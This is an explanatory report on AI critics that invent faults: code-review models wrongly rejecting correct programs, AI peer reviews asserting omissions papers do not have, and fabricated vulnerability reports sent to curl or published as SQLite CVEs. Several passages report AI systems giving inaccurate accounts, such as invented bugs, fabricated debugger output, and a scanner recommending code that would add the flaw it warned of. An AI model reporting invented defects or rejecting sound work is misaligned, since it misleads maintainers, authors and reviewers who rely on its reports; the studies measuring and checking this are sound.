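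In one false alarm, Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed that a multiplier would lose part of a number because the number had only four bits. The model described the line of code accurately but invented a rule of the hardware language, which automatically widens the number because the design stores the result in eight bits.

Mahmud also had other models compare the reasons given for all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts with the real defects. The models flagged 50 (3.8%) that described a nonexistent defect and missed the real one, and a human check confirmed 48 of these. Of the 50, 12 came from Llama 3.3 70B and none from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The count excludes critiques that identified the real defect but also invented another, though Mahmud found no invented defects in a sample of 96 critiques that had identified the real one.

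In the standard prompt, the verdict came before the reason. Mahmud put the reason first for three models that had rejected many correct designs, and their accuracy rose by 7.9 points on average. Asking them to trace the design step by step, with the verdict still first, lowered it by 1.3 points. Doing both raised it by 13.2 points. GPT-4.1's wrongful rejections fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but its missed bugs rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. The change made little difference to models that already reasoned at length before answering.

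The combined change also removed all 15 cases in which a model contradicted its own verdict. In one, Gemma 4 approved a design and then explained that the design computed the opposite of what the task required.

### Running a test of the alleged flaw

Compiling code can expose errors in some review comments. A programmer who followed the advice to call `isPresent()`, for example, would get an error when they compiled the program. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues argue that nobody can check review comments by compiling or running code, because comments are ordinary language, but this is too pessimistic for such comments.

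A critic can test for an alleged flaw by choosing an input for which the program would behave differently if the flaw were real. Of the two flaws alleged in the averaging function from the first section, one was real and the other was invented.

| Complaint | Test | Result if the complaint is true | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function skips the first score | `average([10, 0, 0])` | 0 | 0 |
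| It divides by one less than the number of scores | `average([0, 6, 6])` | 6 | 4 |

The tests confirm the first complaint and refute the second. But if the critic had offered the first test in support of the second complaint, the wrong average would have seemed to confirm it, although the skipped score was the cause. A failed test shows that something is wrong, but it supports a particular reason only if that reason would produce the result and the alternatives wouldn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash made this mistake with the faulty simulation in Berman and colleagues' study.

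Jin and Chen used tests to filter out wrongful rejections. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions on the collection's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the requirement. They then compared the results:

- If both versions passed and behaved alike, the fix was unnecessary, so they accepted the original.
- If only the original passed, they accepted it too.
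- If only the fix passed, the rejection stood.
- If both failed, they went back to the collection's own tests and let the model judge again, up to twice.

Averaged over the five models, wrongful rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. In most settings, the filter let a few more buggy programs through. It also relied on the collection's tests, which were written to recognise correct solutions, and few reviewers have such tests. Like Tang and colleagues' check of repaired solutions, the filter tests the fix and not the reason given for it, so an invented reason can go undetected if the fix works.

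*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) measures whether an automated reviewer's comments are useful by turning human reviewers' feedback into tests. A coding model revises the program according to the automated comments, and the benchmark runs the tests on the result. The automated reviewer scores well if its comments lead to the right repair, and any problems it invents don't lower its score unless the changes they prompt break a test.

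### Criticisms of statistical models

An earlier system, *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024), applied the same idea to science. In it, a language model criticises a statistical model, meaning a formula that is supposed to describe how some data arose. The researchers worried that the critic would invent faults, so they required it to express each criticism as a short Python function that computes one number from a dataset. For example, to claim that a model of radon levels in houses ignores the difference between floors, the critic could compute how much higher the average is in basements than on first floors.

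The system then generates many artificial datasets from the statistical model and computes the same number for each. The *p*-value is

(artificial datasets whose number is at least as large as the real one) / (all artificial datasets).

If only 2 of 1,000 artificial datasets have such a large difference between floors, the *p*-value is 0.002, and the model probably does miss something. If 400 do, the criticism has no support. With 20 independent criticisms of a perfect model and a cut-off of 0.01, at least one would pass by chance about 18% of the time, so CriticAL applies a stricter standard when it tests more criticisms.

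In one trial, Li and colleagues simulated radon data that depended on the floor and on uranium in the ground, then added two irrelevant columns. They left the floor out of the statistical model. Of CriticAL's 20 criticisms, five passed the test. Four correctly identified the missing floor variable, and the fifth correctly noted that the range of values was wrong but did not explain why. A language model without the tests gave generic advice, and revisions based on that advice often added the irrelevant columns to the statistical model.

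A small *p*-value establishes that the data and the model differ in the stated way. A language model then writes the explanation of the difference, which the method does not test, as the fifth criticism shows.

### Reviewers that must reproduce a bug

Some AI code reviewers now must demonstrate a bug before reporting it. Anthropic's ultrareview service uses a group of agents to look for bugs in a code change. According to Anthropic's product description, the service independently reproduces and verifies every finding it reports, but this claim is not a measured error rate.

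In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) explains why he made such a step compulsory. He used groups of AI agents to search for security flaws in widely used software and assigned some agents to refute the others' findings. In OpenSSL, an encryption library, more than 80 agents, including all ten dedicated reviewers, endorsed a flaw that did not exist.

The supposed flaw was a padding oracle, which an attacker exploits by sending altered versions of an encrypted message and watching how the program responds. If it responds differently when the decrypted text has the right format, the attacker can gradually work out the secret. The agents assumed that any message with the right format would yield the real key, but only the original message does. An altered message with the right format yields a wrong key, which fails a later check, so the attacker sees the same response as for a badly formatted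 message.

Another agent that had not seen the earlier discussion compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. Both cases with a wrong key gave the same result, which refuted the claim. Agarwal then required an empirical test before disclosing any security flaw. He later found real vulnerabilities with the revised method, but he had changed several things at once, so his results don't show how much the tests contributed.

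A test can also mislead. In Agarwal's work on wolfSSL, another encryption library, one test seemed to confirm that the library leaked information, but the test had detected its own calculation. Failing to reproduce a bug doesn't prove there isn't one. Agarwal's agents unanimously dismissed a flaw in an image-colour library because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file. Another agent then found a way to trigger it with 4.8 kilobytes, and the flaw became a publicly registered vulnerability.

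### Complaints that tests cannot settle

Comments about readability, naming or design usually can't be checked with a test, because the program gives the same output either way. Bugs that depend on rare timing or unusual hardware can be tested in principle, but the test may be too hard to build or may fail only occasionally.

A test can't establish what a program is supposed to do. Suppose a critic complains that the averaging function should refuse negative scores, and writes a test that expects an error. The test fails because the function accepts them. This confirms the critic's description of the code but not the requirement, which the critic may have made up. Tests are therefore less useful against added requirements and misreadings, which made up about a quarter of the wrongful rejections in Jin and Chen's study. Someone has to compare the complaint with the written requirement or ask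 whoever wrote the requirement.

Agarwal ran into the same problem when his agents reviewed the official description of the C++ programming language. Several agents agreed that one passage was defective, but it reflected a deliberate decision. That decision was recorded only in the change log of an earlier proposal, and no program could have revealed it.

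## AI-written peer reviews checked against the paper

A comment on a code change usually concerns a few lines, and a programmer can often settle it by running a test. A peer review, the report that helps a journal or conference decide whether to publish a research paper, covers the whole paper. Much of it is opinion, such as "The idea is not very original," but it can also include factual claims, such as "The paper reports no ablation." An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. An editor who believes the paper has none may reject it, because without an ablation the authors can't show which part of their method works.

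Claims that something is missing from a paper are particularly hard to check because, although a single passage can refute one, confirming it requires reading everything. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The median paper had 8,500 words in its main text. Most papers came with supplementary files, and one had 129.

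Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of these papers, some by the journals' human reviewers and some by AI models. They also wrote 260 comments on weaknesses of the AI reviews, 37 of which were about a review that criticised a paper for omitting something it contained. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on future air pollution in China for not correcting for a known bias in climate models. The bias is real, but the paper described a correction and gave an equation for it. Kim and colleagues blame the models' limited working memory. A reviewing model reads many files, and when it runs out of room, it summarises what it has read and loses details.

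The style of a review is little help in spotting fabricated detail. Duan and Li (2026) point out in *TADDLE* that a person who hasn't read a paper usually writes a short or vague review, whereas a model that has misread one writes a long, well-organised review with invented specifics. Their collection of 1,800 expert-annotated reviews can't show how often this happens, because they instructed the models to write a deficient review in two-thirds of cases.

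### False claims planted in human reviews

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a large test for programs that look for false claims in reviews. They count a claim as hallucinated if the submitted paper contradicts it or doesn't support it, and they exclude opinions, such as judgements of novelty. Their nine broad types are wrong numbers, wrong names, separate facts falsely joined, wrong attributions, overgeneralisation, faulty reasoning, exaggeration, errors about time, and distortions of meaning in context. Language models and human experts refined these into a tree of 265 categories. Some types, such as faulty reasoning and exaggeration, cover errors other than fabricated details.

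The team planted the false claims in human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, two machine-learning conferences:

1. A model keeps only reviews whose main points agree with the conference's own summary of the reviews, to reduce the risk that they already contain errors.
2. For each sentence, models identify its subject, such as novelty or evaluation, and the types of error that would fit it. A wrong number, for example, needs a sentence with a number in it.
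3. A model rewrites the sentence to include the error, in the same style.
4. Another check discards the new sentence if it means the same as the old one.

The last step compares the new sentence with the old one, not with the paper. A rewritten sentence can differ in meaning and still be true, so some planted claims may be true.

The table shows how four models did on whole NeurIPS reviews. The last column is calculated from the reported precision and recall, assuming that half of the reviews contained planted claims, which fits the reported accuracy.

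| Detector | Altered reviews flagged | Unaltered reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | about 73% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | about 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22% | about 8% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on HalluPeer | 85% | about 4% |

Without special training, the models either flagged most reviews or missed most of the planted claims. Four existing fact-checking programs were 51% or 52% accurate, about the same as guessing. GPT-5.2 did better when it judged single sentences. It caught 73% of the altered ones, and about 70% of the sentences it flagged had been altered.

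Lin and colleagues conclude that general-purpose detectors confuse legitimate criticism with unsupported claims. A paper rarely contains support for a criticism of itself. If a reviewer writes that the comparison methods are outdated, a detector that searches the paper for support will not find any. Even the specially trained detector sometimes attributed an exaggeration to the reviewer when the reviewer was quoting it from the paper.

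The team also tested detectors on 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews, in which annotators had found 20 genuine hallucinations. A version of Qwen3-32B trained only on altered ICLR reviews caught all 20, but it also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without one, or about 250 false alarms. An editor would have to examine roughly 14 flagged reviews to find one real case.

HalluPeer measures how well detectors work. It doesn't show how often AI reviewers invent things, since people wrote the original reviews and the researchers chose how many false claims to add.

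### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI-26, a large artificial intelligence conference that reviewed papers in late 2025, was the first conference to use AI reviews on all its main submissions. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation, but senior committee members could read them when deciding which papers advanced to a second phase. Authors could respond to reviews only in that phase, so if a paper was rejected in the first, its authors could not correct false claims about it before the decision.

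OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the reviews in several steps, at a cost of less than $1 per paper:

1. A separate program converts the paper to text that preserves formulas and tables. In early trials, the model had misread both when it saw only the original file.
2. GPT-5 examines the paper in five stages: its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It can run code in two of the stages and search for related work in another.
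3. It combines its findings into a draft review.
4. It rereads the draft against the paper and lists unsupported claims, factual problems and unclear citations.
5. It revises the draft.

The fourth step is a form of meta-verification, but GPT-5 was checking its own draft, and Biswas and colleagues don't report how many false claims it found or missed. Another model, o4-mini, then screened the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language or bias. It did not see the papers, so it could not have noticed false statements about them.

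The team tested for one kind of fabrication by using GPTZero, a commercial tool, to check whether the 1,356 works cited in 100 randomly chosen reviews existed. GPTZero matched 1,346 to published work, marked eight as uncertain and labelled two as fake. The researchers looked up these ten and found that all of them existed. One of the two supposed fakes was a technical manual, and the other was a real paper cited with the wrong venue. As far as this check can establish, GPT-5 invented no references in this sample and got one detail wrong. The check doesn't show whether the cited works supported what the reviews said about them.

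Authors and committee members also filled in 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews, with answers on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for accurately identifying technical errors. But they also agreed more strongly that the AI reviews:

- overemphasised minor issues (by 0.38 points);
- contained technical errors of their own (by 0.22);
- made wrong or unhelpful suggestions (by 0.11).

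Factual errors and misreadings were among the five most common complaints in the written comments about the pilot. Still, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, which would have limited both the harm from false claims and the benefit of true ones.

These answers are impressions, and respondents knew which reviews came from a model. The overall comparisons also pool authors and committee members in different proportions. Authors supplied about 65% of the responses on human reviews but 29% of those on AI reviews. If authors are harsher than committee members about any review of their work, pooling makes the human reviews look worse. However, authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, so the difference in proportions can't explain all of the preference.

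For a more objective test, Biswas and colleagues had a model plant 783 errors in published papers. The full system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for GPT-5 with a single prompt. The stage that assesses a paper's significance found 53% of the errors on that topic, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%, so the later steps dropped some valid criticisms. The test did not count false criticisms, so it can't show whether the self-check removed enough of them to justify the loss.

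### False claims by human reviewers

People also make false claims in reviews, and one comparison found that they did so more often than models. In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) wanted to distinguish human reviews from AI ones, and expected false claims to be a sign of AI. They took 30 papers submitted to ICLR in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and compared the original reviews with new ones by four models. One program split each review into claims, and another removed about a quarter of the claims as too general to check. Gemini 3 Flash then checked each remaining claim against the paper.

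Human reviews contained 0.32 false claims on average. The models' averages ranged from 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.17 for Qwen3-235B.

Duarte and colleagues suggest that the models engaged with the papers more superficially and made fewer specific claims, so they had fewer opportunities to be wrong. They did not count specific claims, so this is a guess. But the AI reviews made more claims overall. Across the larger set of ICLR 2021 reviews from which the sample came, they averaged about 32 claims each, compared with 23 in human reviews. At those averages, people made about 1.4 false claims per 100, and the models made between 0.1 and 0.5. The explanation can only be right if the models' additional claims were mostly vague or safe.

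The checker's instructions may matter more. They described it as "an extremely conservative hallucination detector" and told it to pass any claim that could plausibly have come from a misunderstanding or faulty reasoning. It was to report only plainly false statements about the paper, such as an invented dataset or a wrong value for an important number. A claim that the paper has no ablation, made by a reviewer who overlooked one in the appendix, could easily pass as a misunderstanding. If models make this kind of mistake more often than people do, the comparison would miss much of the difference.

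The sample is also small. At the usual number of reviews per paper, DeepSeek-V3.1's average corresponds to about two false claims in total. Duarte and colleagues checked some of the results by hand and found them largely accurate, but did not report an error rate.

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study used a broader standard, marking a criticism as correct if the issue existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. They marked as correct 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's best-rated human reviewer and 79.1% of those by its lowest-rated one. The figures were 86.2% for GPT-5.2, 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 81.9% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models were allowed only five criticisms per paper, so they could leave out less certain ones.

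The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because models could make fewer blatantly false statements than ordinary conference reviewers and still misjudge a paper more often than a good specialist. The scientists' ratings are better evidence about the criticisms an author has to answer, because they include misreadings. They also include criticisms that were merely unclear, so the models' error rate of 14% to 18% is not a fabrication rate.

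An editor can't identify the false criticisms by checking whether a human reviewer made the same point. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched no human reviewer's point, and scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of the rest.

The scientists' ratings took 469 hours, so using a model instead could save time. Kim and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with scientists about correctness 87.9% of the time, while two scientists agreed with each other 85.8% of the time. But the agreement statistics imply that the scientists judged nearly nine in ten of these criticisms correct, so a checker that approved every criticism would have agreed with them about as often while catching no false ones.

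### False alarms on unaltered papers

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve reviewing systems on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The researchers made three altered copies of each paper and planted up to four errors in each copy: one in the mathematics, one in a number, one in a citation and one of a general kind, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the main text. The 357 errors ranged from subtle to blatant.

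The researchers also gave each system an unaltered copy of every paper to measure false alarms. These copies could still contain real mistakes, so a reported problem did not automatically count as false. A model first picked out the problems that each review stated clearly, leaving out tentative remarks. Other models and programs then judged each problem real, false or ambiguous.

The table shows the two systems that caught the most errors and, for comparison, GPT-5.5 given a one-sentence request for a referee report. The detailed prompt was 978 lines long. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which combines models from three companies with checking tools.

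| System | Errors caught, astrophysics | Errors caught, machine learning | False share of reported problems, astrophysics | False share of reported problems, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |

On the machine-learning papers, the detailed prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false alarms from 12 to 9, but the share of reported problems that were false rose because the total fell from 131 to 69. The prompt roughly halved the number of general remarks, which are seldom wrong. A reviewer can therefore lower its false share by adding safe comments, even if it raises as many false alarms as before.

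For most systems, fewer than 10% of reported problems were false, but the share varied greatly by subject. For the stronger systems taken together, 3% of reported general problems were false, compared with 30% of reported mathematical problems on the astrophysics papers and 67% on the machine-learning papers. Authors therefore have good reason to check a complaint about an equation before changing anything.

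The false-alarm figures rest almost entirely on automatic judgements. The researchers' human check covered only one paper, and only the matching of reviews to planted errors. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the complaints about mathematics. Skepthical's complaints had already been through that module, which may partly explain why so few of them were judged false.

### Checking citations, algebra and numbers with tools

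Running code can expose an invented bug, and Skepthical applies the same idea to the parts of a paper that a tool can check.

For citations, a model selects up to ten important statements that rely on other papers. The system downloads the cited papers, and a second model decides whether each one supports the statement, based on that paper alone. A further round checks up to three more statements that look suspicious. This goes further than the AAAI check of 1,356 citations, which established only that the cited works existed. It still depends on a model's reading, and the system can retrieve only papers available on one public archive.

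To check the mathematics, a model extracts the central equations and translates them into code. A model from another company compares the code with the paper, which reduces the risk that a misread symbol will lead to an invented error. A computer algebra program then tests whether the two sides of an equation are equal, and another program checks the units. Finally, a model interprets the results.

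The procedure for numbers guards most directly against fabricated details:

1. Two models from different companies separately list numerical statements to check, such as percentages that should add up to 100. For each one, they must copy the number and at least eight consecutive words around it from the paper.
2. A program keeps only the statements on which both lists agree.
3. A third model reads the quoted passage, without seeing the number the others reported, and states which number it contains. The system drops the statement if the answers differ.
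4. Ordinary code does the arithmetic.

An invented number would have to get past all three models. Another model looks for inconsistencies this procedure can't find, and the system discards any of its findings whose quotation isn't in the paper.

The tools helped more on the astrophysics papers than on the machine-learning papers. Skepthical caught 46.7% of planted citation errors in the astrophysics papers, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. In the machine-learning papers it caught 53.3%, but three systems that did not have to retrieve the cited papers caught slightly more. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models had learned the machine-learning literature well enough to recognise many misattributions without looking them up.

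AI reviewers did not always use the tools available to them. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could also download papers, but it never did so during the astrophysics reviews, even with the detailed prompt. With that prompt, it wrote and ran 21 scripts and caught 91.1% of the planted numerical errors in those papers, compared with 80.0% for Skepthical. With a one-sentence prompt, it wrote no scripts and caught 42.2%.

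None of these tools can settle whether a paper lacks an important experiment or whether its contribution is significant.

### A benchmark without false alarms

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and counted how many each system found. GPT-5.5 found the most, 71, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. Litvak acknowledges that the study did not measure false alarms, and that running papers through such models does produce illogical or fake errors.

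With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 caught 66 planted errors but made 704 comments, or about 70 per paper. Most of the comments must have been about something other than a planted error, and nobody checked whether those were true. If there were 600 such comments, the model's score would be 66 whether 10% of them were false (six per paper) or 50% (30 per paper).

Systems that found more errors generally made more comments. Pooling every system's output raised the number of errors found to 93, but an author who used all the systems would also receive all their false criticisms.

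Even the counts of errors found may overstate how well AI reviewers detect mistakes, because planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that every reviewing system it tested did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a model had planted. People who examined 50 of these contradictions rated 34% as not fitting the surrounding sentences, which may have made them easier to notice.

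The seven errors that every system in Litvak's study missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of the pre-registration (the public plan filed before the study) and the statement that all measures, experimental conditions and exclusions had been reported. A careful reviewer would have asked about unreported measures, but none of the systems did. The reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study made the opposite mistake of asking for information that was already in the paper.

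## Fabricated vulnerability reports in curl and public databases

Maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use, get criticism from strangers that they didn't request, unlike the peer reviews that journals and conferences ask for. A vulnerability report is a critique whose verdict is the claim that a flaw in a program would let an attacker do harm. Its rationale is the evidence it offers, such as the name of the faulty function or a record of a crash. When a model writes the report, a person still chooses to send it, sometimes hoping for payment, and may not have checked what the model wrote.

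### A report in which nothing was real

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over networks, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, dissected a fabricated report in an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The function it blamed did not exist, and the crash it described did not happen. Its author, or a model, had also made up a session in gdb, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs, and the contents of the registers, the small stores inside a processor.

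The slides don't name the report, but *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025), which the user evilginx sent to curl, fits the description. Stenberg wrote in May 2025 that this report "pushed me over the limit", according to *open source project curl is sick of users submitting ai slop vulnerabilities* (2025).

HTTP/3 is a version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, and it carries several streams of data over one connection. In the alleged attack, a malicious server sets streams 3 and 7 to depend on each other. This loop supposedly corrupts curl's memory and might let the attacker run code. The report includes a program for the malicious server and debugger output that shows a crash in `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. The prefix `ngtcp2` is the name of a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3.

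The register value is 0x4141414141414141, and 41 is the code for the letter A. The malicious server sends long runs of A's, so the value looks as if the attacker's data had overwritten curl's memory. The details are consistent with each other, but they all depend on a crash that did not happen.

| Item of evidence | How a maintainer can check it |
|---|---|
| Function name | Search the source code of curl and the library |
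| Crash | Build curl with HTTP/3, modify and run the malicious server, then connect to it |
| Debugger session | Reproduce the crash first |
| Register contents | Reproduce the crash first, and allow for differences between machines |

The first check takes about a minute, and the others could take hours. The missing function disproves the report's account of where curl crashes. It doesn't prove that curl is safe, because someone could find a real crash and name the wrong function. A maintainer would have to set up the whole attack to rule that out by testing. If nothing happened, the sender could still blame a different version or setting.

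Expert knowledge can make fabrications quicker to detect. The HTTP/3 standard, unlike its predecessor, HTTP/2, has no dependencies between streams. The curl team closed the report as "not applicable", apparently on the day it arrived.

### From invented reports to accurate ones

curl started its bug bounty, a program that pays for reports of real vulnerabilities, in April 2019 with HackerOne, a company that handles such reports. Six years later, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, counted 520 reports. Of these, 78 described confirmed vulnerabilities, 104 described bugs that were not vulnerabilities, and the team had marked 11 as "AI slop". The remaining 327 were invalid in other ways, so curl had a problem with bad reports even without AI.

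In May 2025, Stenberg began asking everyone who sent a report whether they had used AI, and banning anyone who sent slop. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, he said curl had not yet received a valid report made with AI help. But according to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, people stopped admitting to AI use after three or four reports, and those he banned could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. By November, his list of slop reports had 36 entries.

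By then AI tools were also finding real flaws. Stenberg writes in his blog posts about AI that the first accurate report of this kind came from Google's Big Sleep team on 11 August 2025. According to his weekly email of 13 December 2025, two of that week's six reports were clearly slop and one described a real problem. AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities that curl was then preparing to announce.

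The main changes in 2026 were:

- **31 January:** curl ended the bounty, as Stenberg had announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The new policy, quoted by TechRadar, blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems'". The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub.
- **12 February:** Fewer reports were arriving, but some were still slop, according to Stenberg's email of that date.
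- **1 March:** curl returned to HackerOne without payments, because GitHub's system lacked features it needed.
- **22 April:** In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and were mostly of very high quality.
- **14 August:** curl received another slop report, from a researcher who seemed to have been "grossly misled by his AI", in the words of Stenberg's email that day.
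- **22 October:** In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg described reports as typically accurate and correct, though much too wordy. He said that slop had practically disappeared since spring, although every one of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI.

Fabricated reports are therefore no longer a large share of those curl receives. The table combines Stenberg's figures with those from *curl on OSS-Scanner*, his account of a scan by Anthropic in November 2026.

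| Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Bugs but not vulnerabilities | Neither (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty (520 reports) | 15% | 20% | 65% |
| 2026, before the scan | 15–16% (in April) | about 43% | about 42% |
| Anthropic's scan (45 findings) | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The confirmed share in 2026 is close to the average for the bounty's first six years. The share of reports describing at least some real problem changed more, rising from 35% to nearly 60%. The remaining 42% can't be a fabrication rate if slop has practically disappeared. It may include complaints about intended behaviour and duplicates, which Stenberg says are common now that many people run the same tools.

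Anthropic's scanner presented all 45 findings as vulnerabilities, but curl's maintainers confirmed only five. They had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers that figure. Of the other findings, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. In that one, the scanner recommended replacing correct code with code that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

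### Invented entries in public databases

Reports to curl go to people who know the code, but a false report that goes straight into a public database can spread much further.

A CVE entry is a numbered public record of a vulnerability. Companies use these records to decide what to patch, often with software that scans for affected programs. MITRE, an American non-profit, assigns many of the numbers, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the entries.

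In late July 2026, MITRE published dozens of entries based on advisories from a single GitHub repository. Many concerned SQLite, a widely used database library. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company JFrog checked six of them. They compared each entry with SQLite's source code, built the program, and ran each advisory's example attack with a tool that detects memory errors.

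All six entries alleged that SQLite uses a piece of memory after releasing it. Each rested on a detail that the source code contradicts.

| Entry | Fabricated detail | What JFrog found |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | A function in version 3.41 reads released memory | SQLite gained this function in 2025, after that version |
| CVE-2026-51297 | Another function in version 3.41.0 does the same | SQLite gained this one later too |
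| CVE-2026-51296 | The flaw is on lines 3555 and 3575 of a file | The file has 2,706 lines |
| CVE-2026-51303 | Version 3.51.3 fixed the flaw | The file in question did not change in that version |
| CVE-2026-51300 | The flaw is on lines 1012 and 1026 of a file | One line is a comment and the other is unrelated |
| CVE-2026-51304 | A function with one argument deletes a list that the program then reads | The function takes two arguments, and the program clears its reference to the list |

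A text search would have exposed the first two entries, and checking the file's length would have exposed the third. Someone would have to compare versions or read the code to expose the other three.

None of the example attacks caused a crash. Three ran normally, and three failed because the input was malformed, so they never reached the code they were supposed to exploit.

Berger reports that 54 of the repository's 55 advisories were completely fabricated and that the other described a real bug with unverified details. He documents the checks only for the six SQLite entries. The evidence that a model wrote the advisories is weaker than the evidence that they are false, because it comes from GPTZero, whose software estimates whether a text is AI-written.

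### The missing check

The first entry in the table is an invented flaw that several organisations published or rated. Lutra Security's copy of the record shows that MITRE published it on 27 July with "n/a" for the vendor, product and version. The NVD listed it, with a severity that Berger gives as 9.8 out of 10. The software company Red Hat first rated it 10, then lowered the rating to 7.6. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, copied the description into its own database.

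Nobody along this route had to reproduce the flaw. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, explains that MITRE and most other organisations that assign CVE numbers for other people's software rely on an honour system and often lack the money, software or information to verify a report. According to Berger, NIST, which runs the NVD, used to have experts analyse entries by hand but largely stopped in February 2024 because there were too many.

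The severity score did not provide a check either, because the NVD bases its scores on public information, which in this case included the invented description. According to that description, a remote attacker could potentially run any code on the affected system. Inventing worse consequences would therefore tend to raise the score. Copies in other databases could also look like independent confirmation, although they all came from the same false text.

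MITRE could also have checked with SQLite's developers. Richard Hipp, who created SQLite, wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that MITRE never contacted them. He complained that MITRE apparently accepts an entry without validation but demands validation before it removes one. He also relayed a report from the software company SUSE that it had given many of the entries to Claude, which judged them fabricated. An automated check might therefore have caught many of them before publication.

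MITRE withdrew the entries on 31 July, after complaints from several organisations. According to CIRCL's record of CVE-2026-51297, MITRE withdrew that entry because further investigation had found no security issue. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, updated its copy of CVE-2026-51302 on 1 August, but that version still contained the false description and a "High" severity score.

curl has more protection because it assigns its own CVE numbers, so its maintainers normally assess a claim before an entry appears. This puts the cost of checking on them rather than on everyone who uses the database. Hipp considered the same arrangement for SQLite but thought it involved too much bureaucracy.

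Berger warns that an AI agent that patches software automatically might respond to an invented entry by looking for a function that doesn't exist and changing sound code. He gives no example of this happening.

### Possible reasons for curl's improvement

Stenberg attributes the improvement to better tools. When asked why quality had risen in March, he replied as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In an informal poll, developers from 27 other open-source projects told him they saw the same trend. The end of curl's bounty can't explain the change in those projects.

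But tools that found real flaws in curl were available by August 2025, and people kept sending fabricated reports for months afterwards, so the existence of good tools was not enough to stop them. Those tools may have needed to become cheap and common first, or people who used poor ones may have lost interest.

Testing before submission could also explain the change. Stenberg writes that AI tools now often produce good reproducers (inputs or programs that trigger the flaw), so senders can more easily catch an invented crash themselves. This explanation is hard to separate from the first, because better models also write and run better tests.

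Ending payments changed the incentives, which could explain why reports became less frequent in February. But curl had moved to GitHub at the same time, and some people may not have known where to send them. Reports then rose to record levels without any payment from curl, so most of the people sending them evidently had other reasons. The bounty may still have attracted a different group who would send anything that might earn money.

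Apple, which does pay for vulnerabilities, was still receiving many convincing reports of made-up or purely theoretical flaws in the summer of 2026, according to *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026), which draws on a *Financial Times* article. This suggests that payments matter, but Apple's products also differ from curl in many ways.

The SQLite entries count against any simple explanation. Someone submitted them after curl's reports had improved, and MITRE doesn't pay for submissions, so neither better tools nor the absence of direct payment prevented fabrication there. The motive is unknown, but a published CVE entry may help a person's reputation.

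Stenberg's figures can't show how much each factor contributed. People who send reports rarely name the tool they used, and the changes at curl came within weeks of each other.

### The cost of refuting a claim

One working example proves that some input crashes a program, but no single test can rule out every such input. A person can therefore invent a crash report in minutes, while ruling it out takes much longer.

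Asking for a reproducer moves some of this work to the sender, but only if someone runs the reproducer. The HTTP/3 report and the SQLite advisories all came with example attacks. JFrog could test the SQLite attacks by entering a few database commands, but testing the HTTP/3 attack required a modified server.

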